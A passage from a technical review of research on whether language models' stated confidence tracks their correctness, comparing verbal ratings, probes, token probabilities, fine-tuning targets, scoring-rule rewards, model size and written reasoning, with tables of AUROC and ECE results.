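| Qwen3 14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.697 / 0.843 / 0.828 | 0.127 / 0.058 / 0.089 |

Xi and colleagues also trained two control versions. The first used the same kind of solutions with their original ratings. Its AUROC on the other factual questions was 0.723 and its ECE was 0.522, so practice with the format had almost no effect. The second started from the reasoning model instead of the base model. Qwen's accuracy stayed at 72.9% on TriviaQA and 25.8% on the other questions, while AUROC rose to 0.926 and 0.774. A change in overall accuracy therefore doesn't explain the better ratings, although individual answers may have changed.

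Training lowered Qwen's ratings more where they had been too high than where they had been accurate. On the tenth of TriviaQA questions where Qwen had originally been least confident, its average rating was 67.5% but its accuracy was only 14.1%. After training, its average rating on these questions was 29.5%. On the questions where it had originally been most confident, its ratings were already accurate and stayed at about 99%.

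### Why the choice of target matters

Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen on other targets. One was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct, which is close to the target Cacioli used for Gemma. Another was the share of sampled answers that agreed with the answer being rated, which doesn't require an answer key.

| Training target for Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA: AUROC / ECE | Other factual questions: AUROC / ECE |
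|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.814 / 0.159 | 0.723 / 0.522 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.876 / 0.063 | 0.753 / 0.236 |
| Share of correct samples | 0.878 / 0.093 | 0.747 / 0.227 |
| Probe score for each solution | 0.928 / 0.024 | 0.783 / 0.113 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.930 / 0.012 | 0.785 / 0.099 |

The second row is good evidence for readout failure. Labels based on agreement measure how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true, yet training on them improved the ratings about as much as training on correctness. In Ministral, AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.669 before training to 0.809. The untrained ratings evidently left out useful information about the model's own behaviour. The improvement did not require outside information about the model's mistakes, though the model could have learned to predict its consistency from surface features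 of the question.

Probe scores worked better as training labels than the share of correct samples, even though that share more accurately estimates how often the model gets a question right. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the ranking of questions from one label with the values from the other. Ranking questions by share correct but using the probe's less extreme values hardly changed ECE on the other factual questions (from 0.228 to 0.233). Using the probe's ranking with the share-correct values lowered it to 0.145. The ranking therefore accounts for most of the probe's advantage on those questions.

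Their explanation is that a model can learn the probe's order from its own activations, whereas the share of correct samples also depends on facts that its activations don't encode. The model can only memorise that part for each training question, which doesn't help on new ones. This is plausible, and the trained models did fit labels in the probe's order more closely. It also suggests how both explanations of the confidence gap can be partly right, since only some of the information about correctness is available for the model to report.

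Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation* also uses a probe as a teacher, but it doesn't train the language model to say anything. A probe on the activations after the answer provides the targets, and a separate ridge regression learns to predict them from the activations before the answer. The average AUROCs for five open-weight models were as follows:

| Questions | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
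|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

From these averages, distillation closes 58% of the gap between the two probes on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on maths. Kale reports 66.1%, 58.5% and 31.7%, and the figures may differ because Kale's average the percentages for individual models. The predictor uses the same activations as the probe before the answer, so it has no new information. It does better because graded targets are easier to learn from than right-or-wrong labels.

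Even with 25 training examples, the distilled predictor was better calibrated than a probe trained on 25 right-or-wrong labels. But the teacher was trained on the full training set, so the method needs far more than 25 graded answers. The predictor transferred to other datasets in the same domain, but much less well between domains, for example from factual recall to maths.

### Scoring rules

Researchers can also reward accurate ratings directly, without calculating a target for each question. If the model states confidence c and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a suitable reward is

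R = y − (c − y)²

For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it says "60%" and about 0.24 if it says "95%", while a reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in both cases. A model can avoid most of the penalty for overconfidence by always stating its average accuracy, so the reward can rise substantially before its stated confidence distinguishes between individual answers.

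*ConfTuner* (2025) builds the same idea into fine-tuning. If the model gives probability q_k to a rating of k percent, the loss is

L = Σ q_k (k/100 − y)²

ConfTuner's loss uses the probabilities of all possible ratings, so the model can learn from ratings that it would rarely choose. The paper reports improvements of up to 54.7% in ECE and 14.4% in AUROC over the best baseline. ConfTuner also improved calibration and discrimination in tests of the ADVICE method.

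Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B with ConfTuner in a single run. On TriviaQA, ConfTuner reached an AUROC of 0.913 and an ECE of 0.048, slightly worse than training on probe scores. On the other factual questions, its AUROC was higher than the frozen probe's (0.815 against 0.795), but almost entirely because of SimpleQA, where the model answered only 5% of questions correctly. On NQ-open, the probe did better (0.817 against 0.777). Since ConfTuner used no probe, these results show that a model's ratings can perform about as well as a probe without being trained to copy one.

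However, ConfTuner trained only the final number. After this training, about 22% of Qwen's replies also stated a confidence level within their reasoning, and in 28% of those the final rating differed from it by more than 20 points. That share was 0.5% before training and 0.1% when the model was trained on probe scores instead. Training can therefore improve the final number without correcting the confidence stated elsewhere in the reply.

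In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and confidence ratings, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. According to Xi and colleagues, Damani and colleagues (2025) added a Brier term to the usual reward for correctness, and *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel and colleagues, 2025) also trains stated confidence by reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues trained a 7B model on HotPotQA. It had an AUROC of 0.73 and an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.60 and 0.34 on SimpleQA. Xi and colleagues used a different model and different grading, so the scores can't show which method works better, but calibration was clearly worse on SimpleQA's harder questions.

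Ratings that hardly vary are a particular problem for this method, because a model that never says "40%" can't be rewarded for saying it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first using supervised fine-tuning to make the model produce a better range of ratings, then applying reinforcement learning.

Even after reinforcement learning, a model's stated confidence can predict correctness less well than an estimator that uses the activations. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), the estimator's AUROC was 0.161 higher on familiar kinds of questions and 0.078 higher on others, and its Brier score was better by 0.049 and 0.020, respectively. *When Words Fall Short* studied estimators with full-parameter tuning, which may extract much more than a linear probe can, so the difference need not come from information that was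 available to the untuned model.

### Which errors remain

Ratings trained on the probe's scores also have the same weaknesses as the probe. Xi and colleagues' last training target gave every answer to a question the same rating, the question's average probe score. This worked at least as well as scoring each answer separately, so recognising which questions Qwen can answer is enough to explain nearly all of the improvement.

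The trained model is much less useful for choosing among its own answers. Picking the highest-rated of 16 answers to each TriviaQA question gave 77.8% accuracy, slightly below the 78.6% from picking the most common answer. Perfect selection would have reached 87.2%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 16 answers was correct.

The ratings for competing answers became more consistent after training. Ratings for mutually exclusive answers to the same question should add up to no more than 1, but Qwen's added up to 2.29 on average before training and 1.38 afterwards. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* addresses the same problem by calibrating a model's stated confidence with alternative answers that the model generates itself.

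Confident misconceptions were harder to fix. On MMLU, Xi and colleagues asked each question with the options in four orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, average confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89 for every signal they tested, with the probe at 0.67. Training a model to report the probe's score more faithfully can't correct these errors, because the probe doesn't detect them either.

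## Do larger models and reasoning models show the same gap?

Most experiments on models' activations use open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. If these models state their confidence inaccurately because they barely represent whether their answers are correct, larger models should do better. If the cause is a readout failure, the gap could persist in larger models, because making a model larger doesn't by itself train it to use its internal signals when stating its confidence.

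The gap appears in some larger models. GLM-4.5-Air, which has more than 100 billion parameters, ranked its news forecasts less well than a probe did. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Qwen3 235B's ratings predicted correctness less well than its answer probabilities did. But Llama 3.3 70B's ratings of simple sums did better than a probe. These studies each included only a few large models, so they can't show how the gap changes with size.

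### Size and family in open models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. The largest was Mixtral 8x7B, with about 47 billion parameters. On eight classification tasks, the researchers asked each model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, then compared the score with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. Across individual questions, the two correlated at only 0.135 on average. Averages over whole tasks correlated at 0.48, so comparing only averages would have made the scores look much more informative than they were.

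The correlation tended to rise with size in base models but stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned ones. A readout that gets worse as tuned models grow could explain this, but so could a lack of variation, because the larger tuned models often gave their chosen option a probability close to 1. The correlation also measures agreement between two outputs, not how well either predicts correctness, so it could fall even as the scores became more accurate.

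Family and version mattered too, and newer models weren't always better. The average correlation fell from 0.340 in Qwen2.5 to 0.218 in Qwen3, and the standard deviation of the scores in the 14B base models fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of a model's scores helped predict the correlation. Once they accounted for the distributions of scores and probabilities, size, family and version generally had smaller and less consistent effects. The spread depends partly on the prompt, because using the same score in both worked examples made the models' scores bunch together.

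Ghosh and colleagues predicted that probes of internal signals would start to work at an earlier relative depth in larger Qwen2.5 models. They found no reliable relationship between size and depth in models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (rank correlation −0.22, confidence interval −0.56 to 0.21). The best probe scores didn't rise with size either. On questions about obscure subjects, they were 0.935 for the 1.5B model, 0.905 for the 3B and 0.863 for the tuned 7B. Good probe scores in a small model fit the readout failure explanation, but much of what these probes detect is available from the question's wording alone.

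### Two studies of vision-language models

Models that accept images seem to have an especially large gap. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models on 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels, both unaltered and with 18 kinds of damage such as blur or darkness. Qwen2-VL 2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its stated confidence was usually close to chance at detecting errors, while the average probability of its answer tokens mostly had an AUROC above 0.9. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a readable confidence rating in only one of five pilot attempts.

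Many of these scores rest on very few errors. On undamaged photographs, Qwen2-VL answered 99 of 100 questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.92 for token probability depends on how a single wrong answer ranked. Ferdous reports a narrow confidence interval for this score, but it comes from resampling the same 100 answers, which can't introduce a different error. In severe darkness, the condition with the most errors, accuracy was 22% and stated confidence did no worse than token probability, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.62.

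In a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), Ferdous tested whether the gap changes with model size. Ferdous also used *4-bit* versions of the models, which save memory by storing each weight less precisely. The table shows average AUROCs over the 19 conditions, leaving out those with too few errors.

| Qwen2-VL version | Stated confidence | Token probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, full precision | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
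| 2B, 4-bit | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

Ferdous compares the 4-bit versions of the 2B and 7B models and concludes that the gap widens with size. But compression had badly damaged the 2B model's token probabilities, and the 4-bit 7B model has a smaller gap than the full-precision 2B model. Without a full-precision 7B model, the study can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks with size. The 4-bit 2B model also gave no readable rating in 36% of its replies, so its figure for stated confidence covers only the other 64%.

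The two studies' results also differ for severe darkness. The same full-precision 2B model was 60% accurate in the follow-up, compared with 22% in the first study, so the prompt or the grading may have changed the first result. The follow-up shows fairly clearly that the 7B model's ratings still fell far short of its own token probabilities, but this is a gap between two outputs, and neither study trained a probe.

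### A pattern that held for one model

Results from one model may not carry over even to other models in the same family. In *Not One Belief*, a model answered a short question, and then the user asked again, agreed, or called the answer wrong and supplied another one. Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell by about ten percentage points when the user merely asked again, although its accuracy hardly changed. Its confidence fell by fifteen points when the user supplied the correct answer, even though this raised its accuracy to 84.5%.

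Qwen2.5 7B was the only model with usable ratings whose stated confidence fell after all four kinds of message on every dataset tested. The 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 became slightly more confident when the user agreed, and Microsoft's Phi-4 became more confident after every kind of message. The finding that a frozen probe follows the answer a model keeps was also less general than it first seemed. On questions left out of the probe's training, it held for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B but not for four other models.

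The same experiment shows that the gap can reverse within a conversation. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B on 195 questions before and after the user argued for a wrong answer.

| Signal | First answer | After the user's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The probe was trained only on first answers, so its performance may have dropped because it fit the new situation poorly, not because the information was lost. P(True) performed well both times. It matched the probe on the first answers, so the model could already express most of what the probe found, though not as a stated number.

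### Ratings from frontier models

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected ratings from 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The table lists models of one generation from smallest to largest. For Claude and GPT-5.4, whose sizes aren't public, it goes by product tier.

| Family | AUROC of stated confidence |
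|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.498; 4B: 0.528; 12B: 0.505; 27B: 0.565 |
| GPT-5.4 | nano: 0.582; mini: 0.651; full: 0.649 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 0.767; Sonnet: 0.795; Opus: 0.798 |

Size made a modest difference within each generation. Some changes between generations were much larger, from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Training therefore seems to matter more than size here, although a new generation usually changes many things.

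AUROC is hard to compare between models because each model makes different mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. It rates all its correct answers and ten of its errors at 95%, and the other 30 errors at 50%. Its AUROC is (30 + ½ × 10) / 40 ≈ 0.88. A stronger model corrects 25 of the 30 errors rated at 50% and rates the corrected answers at 95%. Its other answers and ratings are the same as the first model's. Fifteen errors remain, and AUROC drops to (5 + ½ × 10) / 15 ≈ 0.67.

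Gemma 4 31B improved on Gemma 3 27B mostly by making fewer confident mistakes, rather than by recognising them better. Cacioli took 321 questions that Gemma 3 had answered wrongly with a confidence rating of 70 or more. Gemma 4 answered 82.6% of them correctly, but its confidence in the remaining errors was only 2.7 points lower.

Claude Opus 4.5 looks different on 80 such questions from Opus 4.1. It corrected only 35%, but its confidence in the remaining errors was 7.9 points lower, which Cacioli calls a genuine improvement in monitoring. However, the model's confidence was also 7.8 points lower on the questions it now got right, so the drop mostly reflects how hard the questions were rather than whether its answers were correct.

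*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* states that in Cacioli's earlier work, ratings from seven frontier models all failed the validity screen. In the atlas, 28 of 33 models passed. The atlas screen is easier to pass because it counts only ratings of 90 or more as high, whereas the screen of small models used a threshold of 50. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), Cacioli says that the first version of the screen and two companion papers contained errors that changed their main results. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence about frontier models.

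How a model expresses doubt matters at this scale too. Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a test in which they kept or withdrew each answer, and their AUROC on that test had a rank correlation of 0.00 with their AUROC in the atlas. Gemma 3 12B and 27B passed the validity screen on the withdrawal test, but their confidence ratings on MMLU separated right from wrong answers at close to chance. These results might mean that the numerical format hides usable information, but the two tests used different questions, and Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) cautions that withdrawals may partly measure response style.

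Other tests of frontier models give mixed results. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* measured behaviour instead of ratings and found that models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong signs of being able to assess and use their own confidence. *MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, found that accuracy didn't predict this kind of ability across twelve frontier models, and that accurate models routinely approved their own errors. *LLM Metacognition*, a research post by the company Pareto, suggests why size might help so little. In 19 frontier models, confidence stated before answering followed a shared estimate of which questions are hard and was only weakly related to the model's own performance.

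It is hard to measure how well stated confidence tracks correctness in very accurate models, because they make few errors. On 108 medical questions, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5, which made six errors, and 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini, which made four. GPT-5.5 made no errors, and its stated confidence averaged 78.6%, about 21 points too low. Overconfidence remains a problem on much harder questions, as Wang and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam.

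Outside researchers can't record a closed model's activations, so good ratings from one don't show that the gap has disappeared. Ratings with an AUROC of 0.80 might reflect everything the activations reveal about correctness, or much less. Qwen3 14B's ratings on EntityQuestions were about that good, and only a probe showed that the model could do better. A partial check is possible for GPT-4o because researchers could obtain its answer probabilities, which predicted correctness on SimpleQA much better than its ratings did.

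### How written reasoning could carry uncertainty

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which gives information about correctness another route to the confidence rating. Within a single token's computation, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so if a late layer represents a second answer as almost as plausible as the first, the earlier layers can't use that. Once the model writes "or it could be Hamburg", those words become input that every layer can attend to at every later position, including the one where the model produces its rating.

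Writing out reasoning can also create information that wasn't there before. If a model works through a problem twice and gets different results, the disagreement is evidence that it is unreliable, much like the evidence from repeated sampling. Podolak and Verma's account depends on this effect. Better ratings after reasoning are therefore compatible with both explanations, since the text may transmit an existing signal or produce a new one.

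Reasoning can also make a model's stated confidence less accurate. The model's earlier sentences become part of its input, so every later step can depend on a wrong one that was stated as fact. The result may be a fluent argument for one answer, with little trace of the model's initial uncertainty.

### Does reasoning improve the ratings?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that calibration improved over the course of the chain of thought. Qwen3 was better calibrated in its thinking mode than when it reasoned step by step in its ordinary mode. Models without reasoning training also improved on both datasets tested when the prompt included three examples of slow, self-questioning reasoning from another model. Reasoning training therefore isn't necessary for better calibration, although the examples may also have taught the models a more cautious style.

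In a similar comparison in the atlas, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3 Next 80B has an AUROC of 0.745 and the "Instruct" version has 0.637. The two versions were trained differently, so the written reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

However, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging their own answers. Training smaller models on the written reasoning of larger ones also impaired the smaller models' self-assessment. This fits Cacioli's screen of 3–9B models, where an 8B model trained this way gave saturated ratings like the others.

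Part of the disagreement may come from changes in accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is always 95% and reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15 without any change in its ratings. In a model whose confidence varies, discrimination can get worse if reasoning mainly fixes the errors that would have received low confidence, as in the example of the stronger model above. Reasoning could therefore improve ECE and worsen discrimination without changing how the model rates a given answer.

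DeepSeek-R1 sometimes expressed more doubt in its first confidence rating than in its final one. The two ratings differed on 82 of the atlas's questions, averaging 82.0 for the first, which could come from within the reasoning, and 87.4 for the last. Using the final ratings instead of the first barely changed how well confidence ranked the model's answers, with overall AUROC moving from 0.769 to 0.766. Even an informative rating may not be an estimate of correctness, because reasoning models' ratings also predicted which answers the models would withhold better than they predicted which answers were right.

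A cleaner experiment would fix the answer first and let the model reason only about whether it is right. Researchers could then test whether the model's confidence rating after that reasoning predicts correctness better than a probe on the activations from before it. If an early probe did as well as the rating, the reasoning would mostly have transmitted information the model already had. If the rating did clearly better than any early probe, the reasoning would probably have produced new information.
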